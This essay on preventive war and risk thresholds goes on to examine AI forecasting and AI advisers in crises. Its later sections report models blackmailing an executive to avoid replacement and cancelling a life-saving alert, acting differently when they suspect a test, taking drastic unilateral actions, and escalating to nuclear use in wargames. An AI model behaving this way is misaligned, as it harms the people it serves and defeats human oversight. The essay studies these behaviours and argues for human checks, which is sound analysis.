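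Under these limits, a threatened state faces some danger that it may not remove by force. Blum and Luban (2014), in *Unsatisfying Wars*, argue that no state has a right to zero risk. They mainly discuss when a war must end, but treat that question as the mirror image of when one may begin. A state that fights to make its own people safer usually endangers others, many of them innocent. They propose that it may not do this once its own risk has fallen to a "morally legitimate bearable" level. *Risking aggression* reaches a similar conclusion about preventive war, arguing that global peace requires states to accept some risk of aggression.

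It is hard to decide how much risk is bearable. Blum and Luban consider using the level of risk that a state lived with before the conflict, but that level could be nearly unlivable for a country in perpetual conflict. As a rule of thumb, they suggest comparing the danger with others that the state accepts, such as crime, disease and pollution. In the earlier example, a 1 percent yearly chance of losing 500,000 lives amounts to an expected 5,000 deaths a year, while about 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year. A government that would invade another country to remove the first danger, but would not lower a speed limit to reduce the second, should at least explain the difference.

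A government that tolerates less risk from an enemy than from road accidents may have a good reason. Unlike cars, an enemy can become more dangerous if nobody confronts it, and half a million deaths in one day could destroy a country's institutions in a way that road deaths do not. Blum and Luban accept that people can reasonably make this distinction, so they treat inconsistency only as a likely sign of irrational fear. The comparison would not settle whether to strike, but it would require a government to explain why this danger justifies a war.

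### Asking the Security Council first

Outside review can allow exceptions without letting each government grant its own. The UN panel of 2004 wanted the Security Council to do this for distant dangers. If the Council refuses to authorise force, the panel argued, there will by definition be time for negotiation, deterrence and containment, and the state can raise the use of force again later. The panel also wanted the Council to ask whether the threat was serious enough, whether force was a last resort and whether it would probably do more good than harm. According to Chatham House (2005), governments at the World Summit in September 2005 affirmed that the existing Charter was sufficient to deal with the full range of threats.

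The Iraq crisis had already tested a very similar procedure. In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously sent inspectors back. In March 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain sought a further resolution but withdrew it when they could not find enough votes. On the evidence presented, the Council was right to hold back. The three governments did not accept its refusal, and the invasion began within days.

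Critics object that a permanent member can veto action to protect a client or annoy a rival, whatever the evidence. France had said it would vote against the resolution on Iraq. Doyle complains that because the present system cannot act without Council approval, states that do act do so "only reflexively, instinctively". The veto did little harm in 2003, because the threat did not exist. It would matter if the evidence were good and the last chance to act came early. The panel's point about time holds only if the threat can still be dealt with later, and a government that believes its chance to act is passing denies that it can.

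### Review before and after, with penalties

In Banta's account, Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane think the Council's procedure is too strict, because a veto can block a good case for force, and too lax, because members who approve a bad one are never held accountable. They would require a state to submit its evidence to an impartial public review before it strikes and to undergo another review afterwards. The state would face significant penalties if the second review found that it had misjudged the threat or used too much force. If it had been right, its strike would have benefited the world, and states that stayed out might have to help pay for reconstruction or keep the peace. If a veto blocked the Council, a coalition of reasonably democratic states could authorise the strike instead.

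The penalty is the clever part. If a state must pay F whenever its strike proves to be a false alarm, the strike threshold becomes

(C + qL + F) / ((e + q)L + F)

With the earlier figures and a penalty of 100, this is 170/950, so the threshold rises from 8.2 percent to about 18 percent. A penalty of 100 also equals the harm that a needless strike did to the target's people in the earlier example, so it would give a government that cares only about its own country a reason to take that harm into account.

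But the penalty works only if the state expects it to be imposed. If the state sees only a one in five chance of being penalized, the expected penalty is 20 and the threshold is 10.3 percent, not much higher than with no penalty at all. The states most able to launch a preventive war are also the hardest to penalize. Buchanan replies that they need credibility and allies, which gives them a reason to submit. Luban later expressed sympathy for the idea but noted that the institutions do not exist. Shue thought it might help break the circle of mutual fear.

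The review afterwards would also work better for judging whether Iraq had weapons than for judging what Iran intended. A panel could still judge whether the attackers had assessed the evidence on Iran carefully, which is all the scheme strictly requires, but the attackers would control most of that evidence.

Under this proposal, a public review of the case against Iraq in early 2003 would have compared the claims about aluminium tubes and uranium from Niger with the inspectors' findings, and the nuclear case would probably have failed. The claim about chemical and biological weapons might well have survived, since many independent experts believed it. After the war, David Kay's reports would have provided grounds for a penalty. The proposal's weak point is the democratic coalition. Britain, Spain, Australia and Poland supported the war, while France, Germany and Canada did not, so the coalition's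 decision might have depended on which states belonged to it. Other critics object that any such coalition gives some states special rights to govern the rest.

Banta worries about the aftermath of even a carefully reviewed war. He supposes that the invasion of Iraq had met the scheme's conditions and concludes that the reforms would still not have reduced the later harm enough. People in an invaded country cannot know that the invader's aims are limited. They are likely to resent being attacked over something their government had not yet done, and the review could not control their response.

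Lee makes a more basic objection, that review cannot make people liable to attack for an aggression nobody has committed. According to Banta, he thinks Buchanan and Keohane's institutions deal best with worries about consequences. If Lee is right, an impartial commission would only reduce how often people are wrongly attacked. Someone who cares mostly about the number of needless wars would still think the commission worthwhile.

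### A review office at home

Stern and Wiener's proposal would require much less of the world. American regulators must already submit costly health and environmental rules to the White House, which checks the cost-benefit analysis and can send a rule back. Stern and Wiener point out that counterterrorism measures, including wars, face no comparable check, although they can do far more damage. The White House office they propose for their portfolio analysis would provide that check, and they suggest that other governments or the Security Council could set up counterparts.

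No foreign state could veto such a review, and the reviewers could see secret evidence that a government would never show to the Council. Over Iraq, they would probably have accepted the agencies' mistaken belief in chemical weapons, because they would have had no other source. They could have done better on questions the agencies' estimate did not cover. Somebody would have had to write down how long an occupation might last, how many people it might kill, whether it would help al-Qaeda recruit, and what would happen if the $50 billion estimate was wrong.

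The weakness is that the office would work for the president who wanted the war. He could appoint its head and ignore or conceal its advice, and the dispute over Gabbard's testimony shows how awkward it is for an official to contradict a president in public. It would help if the office also reported to Congress, because legislators could at least ask for its analysis before voting.

Supporters of early action will object that outside review causes delay. That objection is decisive for a missile already in flight, but nobody proposes review in that case. Iraq was years from a bomb by the agencies' own estimates, which left time for a review. A two-month review would have moved the vote in Congress from October to December 2002, after the inspectors had returned, though postponing the vote might also have eased the pressure on Iraq to cooperate with them.

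## AI systems as judges of distant threats

Anyone reviewing the case for a strike needs an estimate of how likely an attack is, and an AI system could supply one. *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that Mantic, a British company that sells AI forecasts, has worked for the British government, though that work may not have concerned war. If a system only gives advice, a mistaken estimate does harm only when somebody follows it, but an AI agent, which carries out tasks on its own, could act on the estimate before anyone had seen it.

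### How well AI systems forecast

In February 2026 professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems. Metaculus (2026), which runs a public forecasting platform, projected that AI could overtake its ordinary users by April and its selected professionals by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems had matched the best human forecasters on its own continually updated set of questions. On 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang told reporters that building the winner took him less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars (Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

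The cup does not prove that AI systems forecast better than the best people, who may not have entered. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) calls recent tournament successes "exhibition results". Its author works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, so he had no commercial reason to understate those successes.

An AI adviser only needs to forecast better than the officials a government would otherwise rely on, not better than the best forecasters. Jeffrey Friedman found that those officials would have scored better by answering 50 percent to every question. That standard seems low, although the officials' scores can't be compared directly with the AI systems' scores because the two groups answered different questions.

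AI systems do well partly because they can do far more research than people. Telling the Future describes Preseen's system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and says a language model can do a week of a person's research in half an hour. It can look up a base rate for almost every part of a question, where a person would guess. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from top human forecasters costs over $10,000 and takes a week, compared with a few dollars and ten minutes for one company's system. At that price, a government could ask every question in both directions ("Will they attack?" and "Will they refrain?") and check that the answers add up to 100 percent, which the answers from Friedman's officials did not. The systems still make some of the same mistakes as people, such as misapplying probability and trusting their own reasoning too much.

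### Surprise attacks

A good average score can hide a serious error on the few questions that matter most. Suppose a forecaster answers 1,000 questions, five of which ask whether one state will launch a surprise attack on another. The true chance is 10 percent for each of these five, but the forecaster says 1 percent. Under the scoring rule Friedman used, this tenfold error worsens the expected average by only 0.00004, on a scale where answering 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. No tournament could detect so small a difference, but a government with the 8.2 percent strike threshold from the earlier example would make the wrong decision if it relied on the forecast.

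Language models learn from past cases, and there are thousands of elections and price changes but very few surprise attacks. Developers can give a system more practice by showing it old data and asking it to predict what happened next. This works badly for famous cases, because a model trained on much of the internet has already learned that Egypt attacked in October 1973 and that Iraq had no nuclear programme in 2003. Withholding later newspapers does not remove that knowledge. A fair test can use only events from after the model's training ended, and few surprise attacks happen in so short a time.

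Attackers also try to mislead forecasters, as Egypt did in 1973. That problem did not arise in the cup's question about an outbreak of hantavirus. The cup's questions also had a four-month horizon, whereas a preventive strike may depend on what an enemy will do in five years. A forecaster at Mantic thinks that people still forecast better than AI systems over periods that long, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this.

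A government considering a strike also has to answer conditional questions about how likely the other state is to attack if left alone, and how likely if struck. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top human forecasters.

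A minister deciding whether to mobilise needs to know what mobilising would cause in this crisis, and even an accurate answer to a conditional question may not establish that. Suppose governments mobilised in 20 of 100 past crises and were attacked in ten of those, but in only four of the other 80. A system that learned this pattern would put the chance of attack at 50 percent after a mobilisation and 5 percent otherwise. But governments tend to mobilise when they already expect an attack, so the figures do not show that mobilising provokes one.

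Early warning looks like an easier task for AI, because radars and satellites produce enormous amounts of data. Engineers can train a program on many harmless events, such as scientific rocket launches, falling debris and sunlit clouds, and it may learn to dismiss these more reliably than a tired officer would. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) sets out the arguments that better detection could give leaders more time to consider a response, and that automated decisions could escalate a crisis before anyone was able to step in.

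AI warning systems would have to learn to recognize attacks from simulations. A program trained this way might well have mistaken the test data that appeared on NORAD's screens in November 1979 for a real attack, because the data would have looked just like its training examples. However accurate the program was in testing, it would need the same independent check from satellites and radars that NORAD's officers had.

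### Language models in simulated crises

Because real cases are scarce, researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes their simulation as having eight model-run nations that responded to one another over 14 days by choosing from 27 options. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Some of the explanations they generated for their choices cited the advantages of striking first.

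Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

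GPT-5.2 escalated much further when it faced a deadline. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline but won six of eight with one, and its median peak on an escalation scale that ends at 1,000 rose from 175 to 900. Four games are too few to prove much, since a player with an even chance of winning each game would lose all four one time in 16. But the change is large enough to suggest that testing a model without a deadline may not reveal how it will advise a government that thinks it is running out of time to act.

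In Payne's games without deadlines, Claude's forecasts of its opponent's next move were off by an average of only 85 points on the scale. But the models failed badly at predicting the moves that decided several games. In one game, GPT-5.2 acted mostly with restraint for 18 turns. Gemini cited this record when it predicted a conventional mobilisation on turn 19, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign instead. In another, Gemini wrote that its opponent's "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but still predicted only a threat. Egypt's yearly exercises misled Israel in much the same way before the surprise attack of 1973.

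Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested first strikes more directly. Nine models each advised a nuclear-armed country on a single decision in a contest with a rival that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Touchent varied whether the model's side was losing, level or winning, and ran each version 30 times. In the winning version, the model's side would have won without launching. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model chose to launch.

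| Model | Losing | Level | Winning | Winning, prompt in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 93 | 40 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 33 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 | 100 | 53 | 13 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93 | 88 | 79 | 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Max | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
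| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 83 | 100 | 87 |

The language a model reasoned in could matter more than the language of the question. Given the same English prompt about the winning scenario, Claude Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs when Touchent told it to reason in English, but in only 37 percent when he told it to reason in Japanese. The strategic situation was identical, so at least one of these pieces of advice was badly wrong. A government that asked only in English would not have known that the advice depended on the language of reasoning.

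Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger and less dramatic test in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models many variations of 151 scenarios written by specialists, five times each, and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, but chose to use them in less than 2 percent. When asked how strongly to intervene against another state's nuclear programme, the usual occasion for a preventive strike, every model tended to choose a middle course. The most forceful model, DeepSeek, chose the strongest option only 9 percent of the time.

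Jensen and colleagues also found that all five runs of the same crisis prompt agreed only 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A government that ran a prompt only once could therefore receive advice that a second run would contradict. Consistency alone isn't enough reason to rely on a model's advice, because Gemini gave the most consistent answers in crises and also chose nuclear use most often.

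The country's name mattered too. Averaged across the models, the rate of nuclear threats or use was 31 percent when North Korea was making the decision and 10 percent when the United States was. The gap may partly reflect real differences in doctrine and partly how people write about the two countries. An analyst who used a model to play North Korea couldn't tell how much of the danger came from the situation and how much from the name.

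### What the simulations cannot show

League and Dawson (2026) had calmer results in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, which put AI players in control of two nuclear-armed countries with a fierce border dispute. Earlier studies had led the researchers to expect escalation, but at first the players avoided war, although they staged nuclear demonstrations. Scenarios and rules evidently matter a great deal, and those in the more alarming studies favoured escalation.

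In Payne's game, the side that escalated more each turn generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so they had good reason to infer that escalating helped them win. In Touchent's experiment, launching was always the surest way to win, and the prompt did not mention civilians. He also presented the decision as a board game, because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A person unwilling to kill anyone might also launch in a board game. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) adds that Payne's scenarios were extreme and that he did not use the companies' best models.

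Payne also included random accidents, which could push a nuclear-level action further up the scale. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post, objects that these accidents could only make an action more aggressive. The objection affects the most alarming result, full strategic nuclear war, which occurred three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action and an accident escalated it. Accidents do not account for the widespread use of tactical weapons, most of which the models chose. As War on the Rocks points out, Payne is more careful about the paper's limits than most of the headlines were.

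Jensen and colleagues did not give human experts the same questions, so their figures cannot show whether people would have done better. They cite another wargame, by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Jensen and colleagues' multiple-choice format also left out requests for more information, so a model that would have asked for an inspection, the best choice in the earlier example, had to choose among the listed options.

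These experiments also provide little evidence about false alarms. To measure how often a model strikes a state that would not have attacked, a researcher has to decide in advance which rivals are dangerous, give the model imperfect evidence and count its mistakes. In these simulations, the models mostly faced an opponent already in open conflict with them. The experiments show that a model's advice can change with a deadline, a language or a country's name, which is a good reason for caution, but they don't provide an error rate that a government could compare with its strike threshold.

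Matlin (2026), in *Position*, concludes that no wargame using language models should inform planning or crisis response without an auditable safety case, a documented argument that outsiders can check. He would use such games to look for weaknesses in AI advisers. He worries that language models can both play the countries and decide what happens next, so a model's error about how enemies behave can become a fact in the simulation. He also worries about "decision laundering", which means making a choice look like the result of neutral analysis.

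### How an AI adviser could mislead a government

A model that reasons well can still give a bad estimate if interested parties choose its evidence. Suppose an exile group writes 200 articles about a secret weapons programme, all based on one defector. A system that counts articles will treat one doubtful source as overwhelming evidence, and a faster search will only find more of these articles. Nor can a model allow for dissents that officials have withheld from it, such as those on Iraq in 2002. Rendall and colleagues add that adversaries can manipulate AI systems, and that leaders who do not recognise this may rely on them too heavily in a crisis. For example, an enemy that knew how a system analysed satellite photographs could park empty trucks where the system would detect them.

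Users can make a model's answer less informative by stating their own view first. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, because the update had made it too agreeable. Suppose a minister tells a model that he expects an attack and asks whether it agrees. If it agrees 95 percent of the time when the threat is real and 70 percent when it is not, its agreement should raise a 10 percent suspicion only to about 13 percent. If a neutral question produced a warning 80 percent of the time when the threat was real and 20 percent when it was not, a warning should raise the same suspicion to about 31 percent.

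Jensen and colleagues measured a related effect by adding sentences to the prompt saying that the crisis threatened the state's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the rate of nuclear threats or use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, and made no significant difference for the other five models. Officials who are frightened or already want a war will tend to write prompts of this kind. An agency could reduce the problem by having someone with no stake in the decision write the questions and by recording every version asked.

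If several offices consult the same model, they can also repeat the same mistake and appear to confirm one another. Suppose a model reports 90 percent of real threats and wrongly reports a threat in 10 percent of harmless cases. The foreign ministry, the defence ministry and the intelligence service all ask it about a danger that seemed 1 percent likely, and all three receive a warning. If the model gives every office the same answer, the three warnings count as one, like the matching screens in NORAD's 1979 false alarm, and the chance that the danger is real rises to about 8 percent. Three warnings from independent, equally accurate advisers would have raised it to 88 percent.

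The instability that Jensen and colleagues found makes this harder to notice. If three offices receive different answers from one model, they may believe they have weighed independent opinions. Averaging many runs would remove the random differences but not an error that the model makes every time. Using models from different companies would help more, though they learn from much of the same text and may share its mistakes.

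Governments and lobbies can also use AI to inflate threats deliberately. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. Training a model for persuasion increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and a well-chosen prompt increased it by up to 27 percent. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

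These conversations covered political issues generally, and the survey participants had agreed to listen, so the effects could be smaller in a real debate about war. But AI conversations are well suited to inflating threats. In 2002 a handful of speakers from the Bush administration made the same case to everybody. An AI campaign could give each voter a different set of alarming details and answer objections immediately, and journalists might never see most of the claims. The number of people who had heard a convincing argument for war would then be even weaker evidence that the threat was real.

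### When an agent can act on its own estimate

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every government would keep to this, and think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Schwartz and Horowitz say one possible attraction is that a threat may be more believable if no person can have second thoughts. They asked British MPs and members of the public about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia, and found some, though inconsistent, evidence that automated nuclear threats were more credible or effective than threats humans would carry out.

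The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected any and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker. Dead Hand was for retaliation, so it did not have to forecast what the United States intended, whereas an automated first strike would depend on a forecast that nobody knows how to check. Dead Hand might even have made a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who trusted it could wait to see whether an alarm was real.

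Some AI agents have taken harmful action when threatened. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested 16 models from several companies as agents with access to a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the agent learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. In a more extreme scenario, many of the models cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life.

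The setting was very artificial. The researchers left the agent few other ways to avoid being replaced and put the evidence of the affair where it would find it. They knew of no such blackmail in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 7 percent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. Anthropic has since reported that newer Claude models rarely or never blackmail in the same tests. But it also reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a developer's report on a model's tests) that this model sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

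In these scenarios the executive did intend to replace the agent, so the experiments measured the agent's willingness to do harm, not how accurately it judged the threat. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes behaviour that could more easily cause a false alarm. In some tests, the model had access to a computer, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users and an instruction to act boldly, and it often did, for example by locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and the police. Anthropic warned that this could misfire if people gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

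### Reasons for restraint, and what restraint costs

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives several reasons against a model taking drastic action on its own judgement. Claude often sees only part of a situation, so it may not know of an innocent explanation for suspicious activity or whether somebody is already dealing with it. It cannot always check a claim, take time to reflect or consult a colleague. Someone may also be deceiving it to provoke a harmful intervention. The company therefore wants Claude to raise concerns or decline to continue instead of intervening on its own.

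The constitution also notes that a model works at a scale no person does, so it can repeat one error across many conversations. Suppose a misleading pattern appears in one task in 100,000. An employee might never see it, but a model that handled ten million tasks a day would see it about 100 times daily and could make the same mistake each time. People's misjudgements about a threat usually differ, so a sensible colleague has a chance of stopping one, but copies of a model may all misjudge the threat in the same way.

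An agent that never acts without permission will sometimes fail to stop a real attack because the person it warned was asleep, did not understand or was part of the plot. An attacker who knows the agent will wait for permission can plan to strike before anyone can grant it. Anthropic's constitution forbids Claude to help build a biological weapon but does not require it to do whatever it takes to stop others from building one. Anthropic acknowledges that this could have bad results in rare cases and accepts that risk.

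If AI estimates improve, letting a supervisor overrule an agent will more often make the decision worse. This would often happen if, for example, the agent's warnings were right 95 percent of the time and the supervisor's judgement was right 70 percent of the time. Anthropic regards its current restrictions as suited to present circumstances and expects to relax them as trust grows. The tournament results are a reason to expect such trust on ordinary questions. However, a good average score does not show that an agent can be trusted to predict rare attacks, and a supervisor may have information the agent lacks.

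### Warning a human first

In an invented example, an AI agent protects a water company's computers. It finds signs that someone is about to use a contractor's account to sabotage the pumps, and estimates the chance at 20 percent. Sabotage would do 1,000 units of damage. The agent could shut down the affected systems, stay silent, or call the engineer on duty, who can telephone the contractor and check the building. A shutdown would avert 90 percent of the damage from sabotage, but would do 100 units of harm by interrupting the water supply.

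Silence has an expected cost of 0.2 × 1,000, or 200. Shutting down at once costs 100, plus 0.2 × 100 for the damage it fails to avert, or 120. Suppose the call costs 2, the engineer judges correctly 90 percent of the time, and there is a 5 percent chance that a real saboteur acts before she answers. If the threat is real, the average cost is then 316, and if it is not, an unnecessary shutdown costs an average of 10. Calling her costs

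2 + 0.2 × 316 + 0.8 × 10 = 73

The engineer has the same role as the inspectors in the earlier example, and the agent can ask for her help within seconds. The agent's best choice depends on the probability it assigns to the threat. With these figures, the agent should stay silent below about 1.7 percent, call the engineer between 1.7 and 43 percent, and shut the systems down itself above 43 percent.

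The upper limit supports letting agents act, but only if their probabilities are accurate. If threats that the agent rates at 50 percent are real only 20 percent of the time, it would shut down the systems when it should have called. Friedman's officials made errors of about this size. The agent's developers could measure this error for common intrusions, which happen often enough to count, but not for a new kind of attack. Until they can, the agent could take a smaller, reversible step while it waits, such as suspending the contractor's account for ten minutes.

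The call also protects against deception and repeated errors. A saboteur who wanted to cut off the water might plant the signs himself so that the agent would shut it off. If 1,000 water companies used the same agent and a faulty software update produced the same signs everywhere, agents that acted alone would cause 1,000 shutdowns, at a total cost of 100,000. If the agents called first and the engineers made mistakes at their usual rate, the expected cost would be 12,000. It would probably be lower, because the first engineers to find the fault could tell the others.

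All this depends on the agent giving the engineer its probability and evidence, unlike Petrov, who kept his doubts to himself, so that she can decide what to check. It also depends on her being willing to disagree. If she approves every shutdown the agent proposes because it has usually been right, her review will delay the shutdowns without preventing any of the mistaken ones.
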